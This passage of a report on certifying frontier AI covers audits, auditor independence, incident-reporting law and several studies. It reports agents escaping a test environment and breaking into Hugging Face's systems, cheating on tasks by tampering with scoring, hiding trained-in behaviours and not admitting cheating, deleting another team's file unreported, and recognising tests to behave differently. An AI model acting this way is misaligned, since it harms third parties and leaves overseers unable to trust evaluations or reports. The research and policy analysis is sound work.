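The level measures the auditors' confidence in their conclusion, so a level 3 audit could establish with high confidence that a company's protections are poor. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, but thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if investment began soon.

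An auditor with deep access could leak the company's secrets. The proposal therefore includes secure computers and rooms in which auditors can run tests without taking anything away. The same arrangement should stop the company from watching the tests or training its models on them. If a company refuses access without good reason, auditors should hold that against it in their conclusions, as financial auditors do.

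The main warnings also come from financial auditing. Enron and Wirecard collapsed after their auditors had missed or tolerated fraud, and Brundage and colleagues partly attribute such failures to auditors earning most of their revenue from a few large clients. Financial rules often treat an auditor's independence as threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of its fees. There are so few frontier AI companies that a specialist auditor might easily earn more than that from one of them. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat supports the group's call for other ways of paying auditors. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their computer systems, are a more encouraging example. They look for unexpected weaknesses instead of working through a checklist, and they still cooperate with the client to fix what they find.

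The proposal's weakest point is the standard auditors would use to judge a company. Its contributors acknowledge that no widely accepted criteria for frontier AI are detailed enough yet. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, but without detailed, widely accepted criteria, nobody can certify that those tests were sufficient.

### What laboratories submit to outside assessors

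At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators could use models only as ordinary customers do, according to Brundage and colleagues. Companies chose whether to participate, and a few of them accounted for most of the participation. The British and American government institutes had tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed.

Anthropic and OpenAI had gone furthest towards this kind of certification. Anthropic gave METR, which evaluates frontier models, its written assessment of the risk of sabotage by its model. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review among the first level 1 audits. OpenAI commissioned an outside review of its safety work on gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, and published excerpts from its contracts with testers. The two companies also assessed each other's models. Anthropic's submission to METR was closer to a safety case,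 because it gave the reviewers an argument to challenge as well as a system to test.

In September 2026 these two companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. Each of the six has since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies' minimum internal standards for technical safety controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before the standards they are supposed to check exist.

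Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, although Desai's company sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules. California may provide one answer. According to Stan (2026) in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, the state has passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent verifiers by 2028.

The same article describes how dependent an investigator can be on the company it investigates. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test (summarised in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026). METR's inquiry into the break-in used about $400,000 worth of AI processing, which OpenAI paid for. Few independent organisations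 could have paid that bill themselves, though OpenAI's payment doesn't show that METR's findings were biased.

### Audits of models with a hidden behaviour

Researchers can measure how well audits work by planting a known problem, much as Harlan Mills planted errors in code. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective. The model gave answers it expected to score well with the program that graded it during training, even when users would not want them. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

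That was one model, so it is weak evidence about audits in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 models and planted one of 14 behaviours in each, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a particular country. They trained half the models on documents describing the behaviour and half on conversations demonstrating it, then trained all of them not to reveal it when asked.

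An AI agent carried out the audits. It investigated each model within a fixed budget, made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran 16 audits for every combination of model and tool.

| Tools available to the auditing agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations that another auditing program had run | 30.9% |
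| A second model that writes many varied prompts (best version) | 58.0% |

The average of 58.0% combines very different results for different models. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of audits of models that had learned from documents. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from demonstrations, and its advantage largely disappeared with the stronger form of training against disclosure.

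Tools that read or changed the models' internal values helped surprisingly little, raising the average success rate on the easier models from 40.2% to 46.9%. One such tool, intended to make the model more honest, lowered the overall rate to 22.3%. This seems to conflict with the 2025 result, possibly because the successful human teams also had the training data, which the agent did not. Training data may therefore be more useful to auditors than access to the weights, although neither experiment tested this directly.

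Suppose one model in ten has a hidden behaviour and an audit finds it 58% of the time. Even if the audit never raises a false alarm, a model that passes still has a

0.1 × 0.42 / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5%

chance of having one. With ordinary conversation alone, the figure is 6.7%. Real audits would also raise false alarms, which the success rates above leave out, since nine of an agent's ten guesses can be wrong without affecting its score.

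The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones far surpass, so current auditing agents would probably do better. But planted behaviours may be easier to find than accidental ones, and newer models may also be better at hiding them.

### How often models recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 models can distinguish tests from real use. It used 746 records of conversations and agent tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read the records and answered up to five questions about each, such as whether the exchange served a practical need or was meant to measure performance. A record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

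The researchers then calculated the probability that a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. This measure, called AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. All 12 models are older than the leading models of December 2026, which may well be better at telling test records from real ones.

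The researchers asked the models directly, so these figures are closer to an upper limit on what the models notice unprompted. The figures also depend on the choice of records. Every model rated exchanges written by one Claude model as more like real use than those written by other models, and which model wrote an exchange explained about 11% of the variation in scores. But a model can also represent the difference between tests and real use without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal values of each of six models, with an AUROC above 0.7.

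Recognising a test matters only if it changes a model's behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several experiments. In one, adding or removing a model's written remarks about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. In another, with open-weight models, the same kind of intervention had little or no effect. The effect probably varies between models, so a certifier would have to check each one.

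According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator has already declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. That was the right decision. A language model might learn to detect tests during training without anybody intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect the emissions test. Li and colleagues suggest publishing a recognition score beside every safety result, which would at least warn readers which results to distrust. Another remedy requires access to the model's internal values. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted those values until it behaved in a test as it did with real users.

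### How often agents cheat

Testers can count how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores them. The security company Gray Swan includes such a test in the public record of its own safety tests, which it launched on 1 December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five runs of each variant. In one case, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file another team was using and finished without reporting it.

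Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models in this test. It gives four of the rates below, and InternetUA reports the others.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
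| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Differences this large are useful to a buyer, and they suggest that developers can do a lot about the problem. The results also don't depend on the developers' own figures, and Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that nobody trains on them.

The rates are much less suitable for a certificate. If the 25 scenarios were a random sample of everything agents do, a result of no cheating would support only the claim that a model cheats in fewer than about 11% of scenarios. Gray Swan did not choose them at random, so even that claim would be too strong. A low rate might also be partly due to models recognising the test.

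Other tests have produced much higher rates. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a British government test of cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one programming test. The models and tasks differ too much to compare these results directly with Gray Swan's figures, but any certificate that included a cheating rate would have to specify the model and the tasks.

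### Learning from incidents

If tests represent use so poorly, reports from actual use become more important, because they can cover uses that no tester imagined and behaviour that occurs outside tests. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes lawmakers as facing an "evidence dilemma": they may lock in bad rules if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. Incident reports supply some of the missing evidence.

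California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, so it excludes capable models trained with fewer.

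The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models applies to companies that sign it. For the most capable models, its deadlines for a first report run from when the company learns of the model's involvement:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

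Companies that don't sign still have a duty under the AI Act to report serious incidents without undue delay.

The Hugging Face break-in would probably count as a cybersecurity breach under the EU code, but California's definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The only other case it covers is a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in that hurt nobody might therefore go unreported in California, although aviation learns from near misses of this kind.

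The break-in also happened during a test. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes agents taking unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation. Reporting rules for AI need to cover a company's own experiments as well as its products.

Less serious events are common. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of agents misbehaving, mostly from programmers' forums. A language model classified the reports and rated 121 of them (3.4%) as severe, meaning the harm was irreversible or critical. The reports are unverified, and there is no count of the tasks that went well, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Testers could still draw hundreds of realistic scenarios from them, including from the 622 reports of destructive actions.

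The main objection to relying on incidents is that some harms are too large to learn from afterwards. If a model helped somebody release a dangerous virus, the first incident might kill millions of people, and better certification of the next model would not make up for those deaths. Some failures also can't be reversed. A company can't recall stolen model weights the way Waymo could update the software in its whole fleet overnight. Brundage and colleagues note that the United States began requiring approval of drugs before sale only after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937, and they hope AI won't need such a disaster first.

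Near misses are a partial answer to the objection, because a model may try and fail to do something dangerous long before any model succeeds. They help only if people notice and report them. For the largest harms, incident reports can add to evidence gathered before deployment but can't replace it.

### Adapting the certificate or refusing to issue one

Supporters of certification argue that even imperfect outside scrutiny can be better than companies' own assurances. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition expects AI auditors to work like accounting firms, investigating companies' safety procedures and legal compliance. Some of the industry agrees, at least in public. A senior OpenAI executive has endorsed a plan for compulsory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.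 Audits already find problems that companies then fix, and the prospect of an audit may lead staff to fix others beforehand.

Sceptics reply that a certificate would imply more than the evidence supports. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. The comparison with accountants also supports the sceptics, because the public tends to believe that a financial audit rules out fraud, although auditors have never promised that. People would probably read "certified" on a chatbot as "safe" in the same way. A weak certificate could then do harm, because a hospital might rely on it instead of testing the model itself.

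The sceptics are right to reject any certificate that calls a general-purpose model safe, because no available test supports that claim. The best automated audits in AuditBench missed 42% of the planted behaviours. But the sceptics' argument is much weaker against narrower certificates. An auditor can certify that a company ran the tests it described on the version it released, and that nobody overrode a failed result. A certifier could also approve the bus company's refund chatbot, which has fixed permissions and can be tested on a sample of real passengers' questions. That approval would last until the bus company or the model's developer made a significant change.
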